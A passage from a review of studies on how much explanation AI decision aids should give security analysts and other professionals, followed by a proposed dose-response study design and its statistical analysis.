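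Only 47 of the 75 analysts finished: 25 of the 37 who had the single number and 22 of the 38 who had the table. The difference in dropout could easily be due to chance, but the results cover only the analysts who stayed. If careless analysts were more likely to drop out when given the table, those left in that group would make smaller errors even if the table had no effect.

### Choosing one's own level of detail

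In a second experiment, Hood tested whether people do better when they choose the format themselves. He recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and asked them to count the errors in four passages of text. Everyone first saw both formats. Half then chose which one to use, and Hood assigned one to the rest.

| Format | Assigned or chosen | Number who finished | Average counting error |
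|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Assigned | 14 | 4.83 |
| Table of statistics | Assigned | 14 | 3.04 |
| Single number | Chosen | 38 | 3.35 |
| Table of statistics | Chosen | 17 | 3.46 |

Among people with an assigned format, the table again led to smaller errors than the single number. People who chose their format did about as well as those assigned the table, whichever format they chose. Most chose the single number, which had led to larger errors when assigned. A manager picking one format for everyone would therefore choose the table if looking only at the assigned groups' results, but the single number if looking only at preferences.

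The error figures in the table come from an appendix to the monograph. The main text gives average errors of 3.30 for the table format and 3.90 for the single number, but it also gives those two figures as participants' ratings of how much they relied on the AI. The appendix shows that they are the reliance ratings. One set of results in the appendix links the higher rating to the single number and another links it to the table format, so we can't tell which format made people feel more reliant. In both sets, people who had a choice reported more reliance (4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.08), but the two groups did not differ detectably in how close they actually came to the AI's recommendations.

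Dropout is a more serious problem here. Of the participants given a choice, 89% finished, compared with only 45% of those without one. Hood interprets this as evidence that choice makes people more engaged, and because he assigned the choice at random, it probably did affect who stayed. But this means the experiment compares the errors of nearly everyone in one group with those of fewer than half of the other. It understates the benefit of choice if the people who quit were the careless ones, and overstates it if they were competent people who resented the format they got.

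The large gap in completion may also reflect annoyance at having no choice. In the sedan experiment, where each analyst knew of only one format, 63% finished. In the text experiment, people saw two formats and then learned that someone else had chosen one for them. A security centre that has only used one format might therefore gain less from offering a second.

People who could choose their format were more accurate but did not follow the AI more closely, so Hood suggests that they worked harder. He also reports that they spent no more time on the task, so any extra effort must have gone into concentrating harder. People who chose different formats may also have differed to begin with. For example, someone who is good at spotting errors might choose the single number because they expect to need little help.

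Participants made their choice once, before starting, whereas progressive disclosure lets an analyst decide for each alert whether to open more detail. The experiment supports giving people some control over detail, but it can't show whether they would know which alerts to examine more closely.

### Fraud analysts and factor weights

Fraud analysts' work resembles alert triage. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) studied a system in which a model gives each online payment a risk score and analysts judge the uncertain ones. Three professional analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as its shipping address and purchase history. They then saw payments with the model's score, and finally payments with both the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had most influenced the score, with those that suggested fraud in red and the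 others in green.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more like the analysts' normal job. They lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, the real rate among payments that analysts review. They also let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation.

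They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed features that could not matter, such as the last two digits of the internet address. In the table below, "revenue lost" is the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions.

| What the analysts saw | First experiment: accuracy | First experiment: seconds | Second experiment: accuracy | Second experiment: revenue lost | Second experiment: seconds |
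|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP explanation | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME explanation | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
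| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to about chance, and explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In the second experiment, explanations did not detectably improve on the score alone, and the real explanations, taken together, made decisions slower.

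The analysts also did about as well with the fake explanations as with the real ones. All the explanations had the same format, so this comparison separates the effect of their content from the effect of the space they take up. The analysts apparently found little they could use in the factor weights. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up warning signs in a payment that an analyst would notice anyway.

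When the explanations were fake, the analysts rated the information as lower in quality and felt less confident than they did with real explanations, but their decisions hardly changed. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and between 27% and 36% with real explanations, although their performance was no better.

Accuracy is a poor guide in the second experiment because 85% of the payments were legitimate. Someone who approved every payment would have caught no fraud but still been more accurate than the analysts were with any of the seven displays. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent payments, too few to rule out chance, but a real drop of that size would matter to the retailer.

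Because there were only three analysts, the researchers randomised the payments instead of the people, and the analysts worked through the displays one after another. Among the displays with explanations, they saw SHAP first and the fake explanations last. By then they may have learned to ignore explanations, which would make the fake ones look less harmful than they would be to analysts new to explanations. Neither experiment compared longer explanations with shorter ones, so the results bear on whether to show factor weights, not on how many to show.

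After the second experiment, the analysts said explanations had helped them see where to look. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their organisation's past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details stood out and they had less to read.

### Security analysts and students

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Mona Rajhans of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tested four styles of explanation for security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

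One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave a reason in two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual style, explained what would have changed the AI's verdict and let people test this with sliders. The hybrid style showed the confidence bar first, and people could click to see the reasoning.

| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) | Trust score (0 to 100) | Decisions changed |
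|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The styles differ mainly in the kind of information they give. The comparison between the confidence bar and the hybrid, which adds reasoning that people can open, comes closest to testing the amount. With the hybrid, accuracy was 17 percentage points higher and people took only 0.7 seconds longer per alert, but their workload was also higher. This is encouraging for progressive disclosure, at least compared with a bare confidence figure. The experiment did not include a fixed display with the same content, which might have done equally well.

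The differences in accuracy are less certain than the published tests suggest. With four alerts per style, a person's score could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so chance has a large effect. If the alerts were roughly equally hard, the averages in the table would give a test statistic of about 3, but Rajhans reports 18.4.

The paper labels its column of trust scores "trust calibration", but the scores come from a questionnaire and measure only reported trust. The paper does not report how often the AI was right, or how often people accepted its wrong recommendations. It describes the changed decisions as justified, but the measure counts every decision people changed after reading an explanation, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

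Rajhans also recommends different explanations for different roles: written reasons first for junior staff, confidence and counterfactuals for senior or Tier-2 analysts, and a summary for executives. No executives took part, and Rajhans does not report results for analysts and students separately. Novices reportedly tended to over-trust written reasons, so it is odd to recommend these for junior staff. Even a clear difference between analysts and students would not have shown how analyst tiers differ, because the students had no security jobs.

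### Three levels of detail for security analysts

*An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026) comes closer to the experiment needed to test the claim about roles. It tested three levels of explanation on 24 professional analysts from financial services, healthcare and government. The first level was the AI's label for an alert, the second added a SHAP chart of the most influential features, and the third added a counterfactual sentence. Each analyst judged 30 alerts at each level, divided equally between real attacks, false alarms and borderline cases.

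Analysts did best with the fullest version, and there was no sign of a peak at the middle level. They were 7.3 percentage points more accurate with the chart and the counterfactual than with the chart alone, and they did worst with the label alone. Their Brier scores, which compare stated probabilities with outcomes, also improved by 0.089 with the counterfactual.

Analysts also became faster as the explanations became more detailed. They took an average of 47.3 seconds per alert with the label alone, 15.4 with the chart and 8.2 with the chart and a sentence. Explanations could save time by sparing analysts from looking things up, but a nearly sixfold gain is surprising when they also have a chart and a sentence to read. The paper does not report whether the order of the three levels varied. If everyone began with the label alone, practice could account for part of the gain in both speed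 and accuracy.

There are other reasons for caution. One passage gives 47 seconds as the time with the label alone, but a table gives about the same figure for analysts working without the AI. The benefit of adding an explanation depends on which condition the figure describes. The paper also cites an article about companies adopting generative AI to support a claim about analysts' accuracy over a long shift. The result is worth testing again, but it is too unreliable to settle whether more detail is better.

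In its one direct comparison of how much to explain, the paper reports that SHAP charts limited to the top seven features outperformed charts showing every feature, but it gives no figures. If both findings are right, adding a new kind of information helped, while adding more of the same kind did harm.

Poinkar and Kazi also report that analysts' experience did not significantly change the effect of the explanations on accuracy. With 24 people, this is weak evidence that juniors and veterans benefit equally. Even with twelve in each group, the difference between the groups' gains would have a standard error of roughly four percentage points, so one group could have gained several points more without the test detecting it. The study also recorded analysts' experience but not their tier, and all of them did the same triage task.

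### Other small studies of security triage

The wording of an AI system's explanations and its early performance may matter, as well as the amount of detail it gives. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI's help. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive. Some relied on the AI more as the session went on, while those who received misleading advice early tended to remain sceptical even after the advice improved.

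If early mistakes have such a lasting effect, two analysts in the same role might need different explanations because of what happened in their first week with the system. But the paper's methods and results do not give the number of participants, and some participants were not security analysts. The paper also says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have received misleading advice early.

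In *ContextBuddy* (2025), Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues tested an assistant that learned from simulated analysts' past choices to suggest which information to consult about an alert. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with its help and took 24% less time. They benefited most when the assistant made its suggestions once, at the start, instead of in several rounds. The study tested which information to show, not how much, and its participants may have needed guidance that a working analyst would not.

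*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a larger study of 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethical approval.

### Clinicians and kinds of explanation

Experiments in medicine have larger samples of professionals, but they also tend to compare kinds of explanation. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners who often use clinical decision-support software. The researchers gave them clinical scenarios with AI recommendations and four classes of explanation: local, global, example-based and counterfactual. A local explanation covers one recommendation, a global one describes how the model works in general, and an example-based one shows similar cases.

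According to a summary by King's College London, the study also included recommendations without an explanation, and some of the AI's advice was wrong. This makes it possible to look for over-reliance, and Naiseh and colleagues found that explanations in general can introduce it. The practitioners thought two of the explanation classes were easier to understand.

In interviews, practitioners' views of an explanation depended on its class and on whether the display fitted the limits and scope of their job. This agrees with what security analysts told Rastogi and colleagues, and here too the preference may depend more on time pressure than on role. The four classes have no natural order by level of detail, since a global explanation of a simple model could be shorter than a local explanation of a complicated one.

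### Separating role from expertise

When these studies compare groups, they mostly compare levels of expertise. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) report in their title that *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. This fits the idea that explanations are most useful to people who could not easily have reached the answer themselves. But the finding concerns correct advice, so non-experts could have benefited simply by deferring more to the AI.

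In hospitals, as in security centres, expertise usually varies with role. If emergency doctors gained more from an explanation than radiologists, it could be because emergency doctors are less skilled at reading X-rays or because they have less time to read them. If the cause was skill, it would be a mistake to give every emergency doctor the longer explanation, because some of them are very good at reading X-rays.

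Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared primary care physicians with members of the public. Both groups diagnosed skin conditions from images with help from an AI, which gave a prediction alone, with text from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions. According to the article, adding an explanation may do more harm than good in some situations. Comparing doctors with the public is useful for studying expertise, but members of the public have no clinical role, and the explanations differed in type rather than level of detail.

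People's *belief* in their own expertise may have a separate effect. In another part of his research, Hood gave 157 online participants tips about film posters and then a test. For some, the tips were relevant to the test, so they did well and came to see themselves as experts. Everyone then decided which films to produce, with advice from an AI. Sometimes the AI changed its wording after the practice round, for example from "likely" to "a 75-percent probability". When it did, participants who saw themselves as non-experts accepted an average of 4.5 recommendations, compared with 3.9 when the wording stayed the same. The change made no significant difference to those who saw themselves as experts.

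Both groups actually knew almost nothing about film production. A promotion could likewise change how an analyst treats the AI's advice before the analyst knows any more than before. A study comparing Tier-1 and Tier-3 analysts would then find a difference that came from neither their tasks nor their skill.

No study covered so far randomises several levels of detail within two or more real roles, although one may exist. Poinkar and Kazi tested three levels on professionals but did not compare analyst tiers. Rajhans included both professionals and students but tested styles instead of levels. Combining the two studies would not fill the gap, because a graduate student with no alert queue and no manager to answer to is a poor stand-in for a Tier-1 analyst.

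## How to design a study that could find or refute a best level of detail

To test whether each analyst role has its own best level of explanation, researchers need a *dose-response design*, which compares several ordered amounts of a treatment, in this case the explanation that comes with an AI's verdict on a security alert. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

### The alerts and the displays

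The study needs alerts with known answers. Researchers can take them from closed incidents that a later investigation settled, and from exercises in which a hired team attacks a network and records what it did. The AI should be wrong about as often as it is in real use, say on one verdict in ten, because more frequent errors would probably make analysts check more than usual. The wrong verdicts should be mistakes the system actually made, rather than correct verdicts reversed at random, which would be easier to produce but in many cases too obviously wrong.

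Analysts would see each alert in one of eight displays:

| Display | What comes with the verdict |
|---|---|
| Level 0 | Nothing |
| Level 1 | One fact about the case |
| Level 2 | Two facts |
| Level 3 | Four facts |
| Level 4 | Eight facts |
| Confidence only | The system's stated confidence |
| Filler | The two facts from level 2, plus irrelevant text that makes it as long as level 4 |
| Choice | Whichever of levels 0 to 4 the analyst picks for that alert |

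Levels 0 to 4 are nested, so each one contains everything in the level below. Unlike the four levels of the phishing example, they all give the same kind of information, facts that an analyst can check. Factor weights would need a separate experiment.

To hold relevance constant, the researchers would first show single facts to other analysts and record how far each one shifts their judgement. They would keep facts with similar effects and add them in random order, so that level 1 does not always get the best one. Every fact must be true, even when the verdict is wrong. Whoever selects the facts should not know which verdicts are wrong, because that knowledge could influence their choice.

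The filler display separates the effect of length from the effect of content. If analysts do worse with filler than with level 2, the extra reading hurt their performance. If they do better with level 4 than with filler, the six additional facts helped.

The design includes a confidence-only display because one number might work as well as a page of evidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but by only two points where it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. People clearly followed the labels, but nobody received the advice without a label, so the experiment cannot show whether adding one helps. The AI was also right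 on only half the puzzles.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did include people who saw only the AI's answer. On visual puzzles, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved on the answer alone. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people were right 72.5% of the time with a language model's explanation, 47.0% with its probabilities and 48.5% with only its answer. The model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on these questions, which may be why the probabilities did not help. The alert study should therefore report how well the system's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

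The choice display would come last for everyone. In Hood's experiment, more than half of the people who saw two formats but could not choose between them dropped out.

### Separating role from task

Analysts from all three tiers would do both triage and investigation, each under a tight and a loose deadline. The deadlines might be one and three minutes per triage alert, and four and ten minutes per investigation. With 80 triage alerts and 32 investigations, the work would take at most six and a half hours, spread over several sessions. If an analyst misses a deadline, the AI's verdict stands and the decision counts as an acceptance.

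This arrangement can separate the effects of differences between analysts from the effects of their working conditions, which a comparison of tiers at their usual work would confuse. Suppose Tier-1 and Tier-3 analysts both do best with one fact under the tight deadline and four under the loose one. The best level of detail then depends on time pressure, and a centre should adjust the display to the length of the queue instead of the analyst's job title. If the tiers still differ on the same task with the same deadline, the difference comes from the analysts themselves.

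Researchers can't assign tiers at random, so they would also record each analyst's years of experience, familiarity with the AI system and accuracy on 20 extra alerts without AI. They should recruit some experienced Tier-1 analysts and some recently promoted Tier-2 analysts. If every Tier-3 analyst had ten years' experience and every Tier-1 analyst had one, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of tier and experience. Everyone would have the same access to logs, whatever their usual permissions.

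### One step or two

In a *one-step* decision, the analyst sees the alert and the AI's verdict together. In a *two-step* decision, the analyst first judges the alert alone, then sees the verdict and decides again. Measures such as relative AI reliance require a two-step decision, but giving a first answer may change how people respond to the verdict.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same*, with 298 people and the student dropout task from their earlier experiment. Asking for an answer in two steps increased over-reliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 1.6. This was surprising because Buçinca and colleagues had asked for a first answer in one of their designs to reduce over-reliance.

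The number of steps also changed the apparent effect of explanations. With two steps, reported trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 with an explanation and 3.20 without. With one step, it averaged 3.09 with an explanation and 3.25 without. A researcher who tested only one number of steps might have concluded that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which number they chose.

The over-reliance result comes from four wrong suggestions, which every participant saw, so it may not hold for other cases. The alert study should use many different wrong verdicts and show each one at every level of detail, to different analysts. In the main part of the study, analysts would decide in one step, as they usually do at work. A smaller group could make two-step decisions at levels 0, 2 and 4, to check whether this changes the results.

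In a *staged reveal*, participants receive information in steps and give a new answer after each one. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles this way.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. A staged reveal is efficient because it compares several amounts of information on the same puzzle with the same person. However, the explanation always comes last, when people have already answered twice and may be reluctant to change their minds. This order is probably not the whole reason for the result, because explanations also failed to help when Cohen and colleagues showed other participants everything at once. With five levels of detail, the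 longest explanation would always come with the fifth answer, so the study would mix up the effect of detail with the effects of repetition and fatigue. A staged reveal is therefore better suited to a pilot.

### The main analysis

The researchers would score each decision with the loss model, giving higher scores to smaller losses. Before collecting any data, they would publish how much each kind of mistake and each minute adds to the loss. Otherwise, they could try different values until a hump appeared in the scores.

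The researchers would calculate the scores twice, once with the same weights on errors and time for everyone and once with separate weights for triage and investigation. As in the loss model, a difference between the tiers that appears only with separate weights comes from the stakes and the value of time, not from how analysts in each tier think.

Decisions by the same analyst tend to be alike, as do decisions about the same alert. A *mixed model* allows for this by giving each analyst and each alert its own baseline. In a simple version, the score at detail level *d* is:

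score = b₀ + b₁d + b₂d² + analyst baseline + alert baseline + random error

Each tier gets its own b₀, b₁ and b₂. If b₁ or b₂ differs between tiers, detail affects the roles differently, which is called a *role-by-detail interaction*. The full model would also let these values vary with task, deadline and experience. Spillner and colleagues used separate baselines for people and cases. The alert study should also let the effect of detail vary between analysts, because assuming that everyone in a tier responds identically would make the results look too certain.

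The researchers would also fit separate models for accepting right verdicts, accepting wrong verdicts and decision time, to explain any change in the score.

### Testing for a turning point

If b₂ is negative, the fitted curve bends downwards. A curve can bend this way without ever falling, so a significant negative b₂ does not establish a peak, although researchers often take it as evidence of one.

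Suppose the true average scores at levels 0 to 4 are 0, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so detail helps at first and then makes no difference. The quadratic curve that best fits these five points peaks at level 2.9 with a score of 1.11, then falls to 0.94 at level 4. It falls only because a quadratic cannot rise and then stay flat.

The same problem occurs in published research on AI. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed a survey of 188 workers that had found creativity to be highest at moderate AI use. The squared term was significant, but a test that did not assume a quadratic found no significant U-shape (p = 0.81). Creativity rose steeply with AI use among the many workers who used it very little. The quadratic curve had to bend to fit that rise, so it fell at high levels of use, where there were few workers.

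Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, propose a stricter test for a hump, which requires the fitted slope to be significantly positive at the low end of the range and significantly negative at the high end. In their example of income and inequality in 29 countries, the squared term was clearly significant (t = 2.89), but the evidence for a fall at high incomes was weaker (p = 0.03).

Their test still relies on the fitted curve having the right shape. In the plateau example, the fitted slope at level 4 is −0.29. If each average score had a standard error of 0.15, the slope's standard error would be 0.17, and the test would mistake the plateau for a hump at the 5% level.

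The *two-lines test* avoids this assumption. It fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, and requires both slopes to be significant and to have opposite signs (Simonsohn, 2017, *Two-lines*). In the plateau example, the second line would be flat. The published paper, *Two Lines*, reports that a quadratic can give false positives 100% of the time in some scenarios.

It is difficult to decide where the first line should end. Simonsohn's procedure picks a breakpoint that strengthens the weaker of the two lines. Five levels leave few possible breakpoints, so the researchers could choose one using half of the alerts and run the test on the other half. They should also use standard errors that allow the amount of noise to differ between levels. One reader found a case where, without them, the test gave false positives about 20% of the time.

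### Borrowing from drug trials

Drug developers face a similar problem when they choose a dose. One of their methods, MCP-Mod, requires researchers to list plausible dose-response curves in advance. *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013) describes the method's two main steps. The first tests whether the response changes with the dose, and the second uses the best-supported curve to estimate the target dose. For explanation detail, the list could include a steady rise, a rise to a plateau, an early peak, a late peak and a steady fall, so that the analysis would consider a plateau and a peak on equal terms.

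The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) requires at least four doses for the modelling step, including a dose of zero. The company that proposed the method suggested four to seven active doses covering more than a tenfold range. The alert study has four active levels but only an eightfold range, so a pilot should check whether eight facts are enough to cause problems. If not, the researchers should add a level with sixteen facts.

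The agency also warns that a sample large enough to detect a response is usually unsuitable for choosing a dose. If researchers choose the dose with the best results, those results will, on average, overstate its effect, because they are partly due to luck. The same applies to levels of explanation detail, so the researchers should compare the best-performing level with levels 0 and 4 again, using new alerts and preferably new analysts.

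### Comparing the peaks of two tiers

If a quadratic does fit well, its peak is at:

peak = −b₁ ÷ (2b₂)

Suppose b₁ is 0.6 and b₂ is −0.2 for Tier 1. The peak is at 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, between one fact and two. For Tier 2, values of 0.8 and −0.16 give a peak at 0.8 ÷ 0.32 = 2.5, between two facts and four. The table shows the expected scores, with the score at level 0 set to zero for both tiers.

| Level | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
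|---|---|---|
| 0: verdict only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1: one fact | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 2: two facts | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 3: four facts | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 4: eight facts | −0.80 | 0.64 |

The peaks are one level apart, but level 2 ties for best in both columns, so a centre could show everyone two facts and lose nothing. The study should therefore estimate both how far apart the peaks are and how much a centre would gain from separate settings.

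The difference between the peaks also needs an interval. If each average score has a standard error of 0.15, the *delta method* gives standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.19 for the peaks. This method approximates the uncertainty of a ratio from the uncertainty of its parts. The standard error of the difference is √(0.16² + 0.19²) = 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 levels.

With a quarter of the data, the standard errors would double and the interval would run from 0.03 to 1.97. It would still exclude zero, but that result would be misleading because the study would not have shown that extra detail ever lowers Tier 2's scores. Tier 2's slope at level 4 would be −0.48 with a standard error of 0.33. The delta method would give an interval of 1.7 to 3.3 for Tier 2's peak, but Fieller's method, which Lind and Mehlum recommend for small samples, would give 1.9 to about 30, far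 beyond the scale's maximum of 4.

Resampling gives a more reliable interval. The researchers would draw analysts and alerts at random from their data, with repeats allowed, and refit the model. They would then find each tier's best level between 0 and 4 and subtract one tier's best level from the other's. They would repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

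### When a difference is too small to matter

To support a common best level, the researchers need to show with an *equivalence test* that the difference between tiers is smaller than a margin set in advance. Half a level would be a reasonable margin here. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

*Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses* (Bretz, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this for two groups of patients. It compares the lowest dose that gives each group a worthwhile benefit, so the method would need adapting to compare peaks. Its example is a simulated weight-loss trial with 350 people and doses from 0 to 1. The estimated target doses were 0.049 and 0.246, with a 90% interval for the difference from −0.526 to 0.132. Researchers could call these doses similar only if they were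 willing to ignore a difference of more than half the dose range.

Bretz and colleagues also test whether two whole curves stay within a margin of each other. In one set of simulations with identical curves, the test detected their similarity in 0.2% of trials with 30 observations per group and in 91% with 150. *Testing for similarity of dose response in multi-regional clinical trials* (2024) compares subgroups with the whole population instead of with each other, which would suit a study with three tiers.

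The same approach can identify a plateau. If the scores at levels 2, 3 and 4 are all within the margin of one another, detail beyond two facts makes no practical difference.

### How many analysts?

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why differences between groups are much harder to detect than average effects. Suppose an explanation improves scores by 15 points for one group and 25 for another, so the average effect is 20 and the difference is 10. If the groups are the same size, the difference is half as large as the average effect but has twice the standard error, so detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as many people. If the effects were 10 and 30, it would take four times as many people as detecting the average effect, and if they were 0 and 40, it would take the same number. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect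 would have only a 10% chance of detecting the difference between 15 and 25. If it did find a significant difference, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true difference.

The realistic error rate makes this problem worse. Suppose 40 analysts from each tier take part, and each judges ten triage alerts with every display. At an error rate of one in ten, each tier sees only 40 wrong verdicts per display.

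If analysts accept about half of these, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for over-reliance at one level, 11 points for the difference between two levels, and 16 points for the gap between two tiers in that difference. For an 80% chance of detection, the gap would have to be about 44 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take almost 20 times as many analysts, or about 2,350.

With all three tiers combined, the study could detect a difference of at least 18 points between two levels. It could therefore detect effects as large as those in the first convoy experiment (35 and 25 points), but would probably miss a realistic difference between roles.

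The researchers could detect a gap of about 13 points if they dropped Tier 3 and the three extra displays, recruited 100 analysts from each of the other two tiers, and raised the error rate to 30%. But they would lose realism, the controls and any conclusion about Tier 3. I think a better plan is to run the full design at several centres that agree to combine their data, and to treat the first centre's results on roles as preliminary.

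Giving each analyst more alerts would also add data, but even 500 decisions would cover only four people if the study had four analysts. In small groups, the usual estimate for a yes-or-no outcome may also not exist if every analyst in a group rejects every wrong verdict at one level. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) proposes a modified estimate for this problem. It also notes that slow recruitment can let conditions change during a trial, as when the security software gets an update halfway through.

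These calculations are optimistic because they ignore differences between analysts in how they respond to detail. Simulation can include them. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes the basic method, which researchers could apply here as follows:

1. Choose a plausible curve for each tier, and plausible variation between analysts and between alerts.
2. Generate data for an imaginary study of the planned size.
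3. Run the full analysis, including the tests for a rise, a fall and a difference between peaks.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion.

Researchers should repeat the simulation with a plateau as the true curve, to see how often the analysis produces a peak that does not exist. They should also simulate several kinds of role difference, since the expected size of an interaction depends on its shape (*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*).

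### What each result would mean

| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| A different best level for each role | Scores rise and then fall in each tier. The peaks differ on the same task with the same deadline. Separate settings beat the best common setting on new alerts. |
| A best level for each task or deadline | The peak moves with the task or the time available, but the tiers' peaks stay within the margin of one another. |
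| A common best level | Scores rise and then fall in each tier, and all the peaks are within the margin of one another. |
| A plateau | Scores rise at first, and the higher levels are equivalent. |
| No best level in between | Scores are highest at level 0 or level 4, or all five levels are equivalent. |
| No conclusion yet | The intervals are too wide to choose among these. |

Only the first result would support the claim by Rastogi and colleagues that the best level differs by role. To support the rest of their claim, the study would have to show that analysts are best at telling right verdicts from wrong ones at that level, and that they take longer when given more detail. A peak in the overall score could come from time savings alone.

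The researchers should decide in advance what would count against the claim. If scores in each tier level off without falling, the claim is wrong for this kind of explanation, even if analysts say they dislike the longest version.

### A trial at a working centre

A simulated queue has no real attackers, and participants know that researchers are watching, so a level of detail that does well in the experiment should next be tested at a working centre. That test would randomise how much detail analysts see by default. They could still open the rest, so nobody would have to decide without evidence they normally have.

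Randomising by alert gives the most comparisons, but constant changes of format could annoy analysts. What they learn from a long explanation may also help them with the next short one. Randomising by shift is closer to how a centre would use a permanent setting, but it gives fewer comparisons. A centre with three shifts a day has about 270 shifts in three months, or 54 for each of five levels. The researchers would need to balance the levels across days, nights and weekends.

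The true answer to most live alerts is uncertain, so senior analysts could investigate a random sample without knowing which display their colleagues saw. The sample must include alerts that both the AI and the analyst labelled harmless, because shared mistakes would otherwise stay hidden. The centre could also add test alerts with known answers, including some on which the AI's verdict is wrong, but it should never change the AI's verdict on a real alert.

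The most severe alerts should also keep the usual display and checks. An independent person should watch the results and stop the trial if one display leads to more missed attacks. Analysts should know about the trial, and managers should not use its records to assess them.

The trial should also last long enough for analysts to get used to the displays. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that suggested when to work and estimated their earnings. Before their first day with it, drivers who saw a range of possible earnings reported more trust than those who saw a single estimate (4.18 out of 5, against 3.34). A study that ended on the first day would have favoured the ranges, but after seven days of use the two groups' scores were almost equal, at 3.52 and 3.59.

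Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished, and the dropout rate differed between displays. Chen and colleagues counted a missed daily survey as a drop in reliance, so some of the apparent differences in reliance may only reflect who stopped answering. A security trial should measure reliance from the alert records and count every shift under the display it was assigned, even if analysts ignored the explanations.

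Practice could move the best level of detail in either direction. Analysts may learn to find the useful line in a long explanation, or they may stop reading explanations after a month of correct verdicts. The researchers should estimate the curve separately for the first and last weeks of the study, and repeat the comparison after any update that changes how often the AI is wrong.
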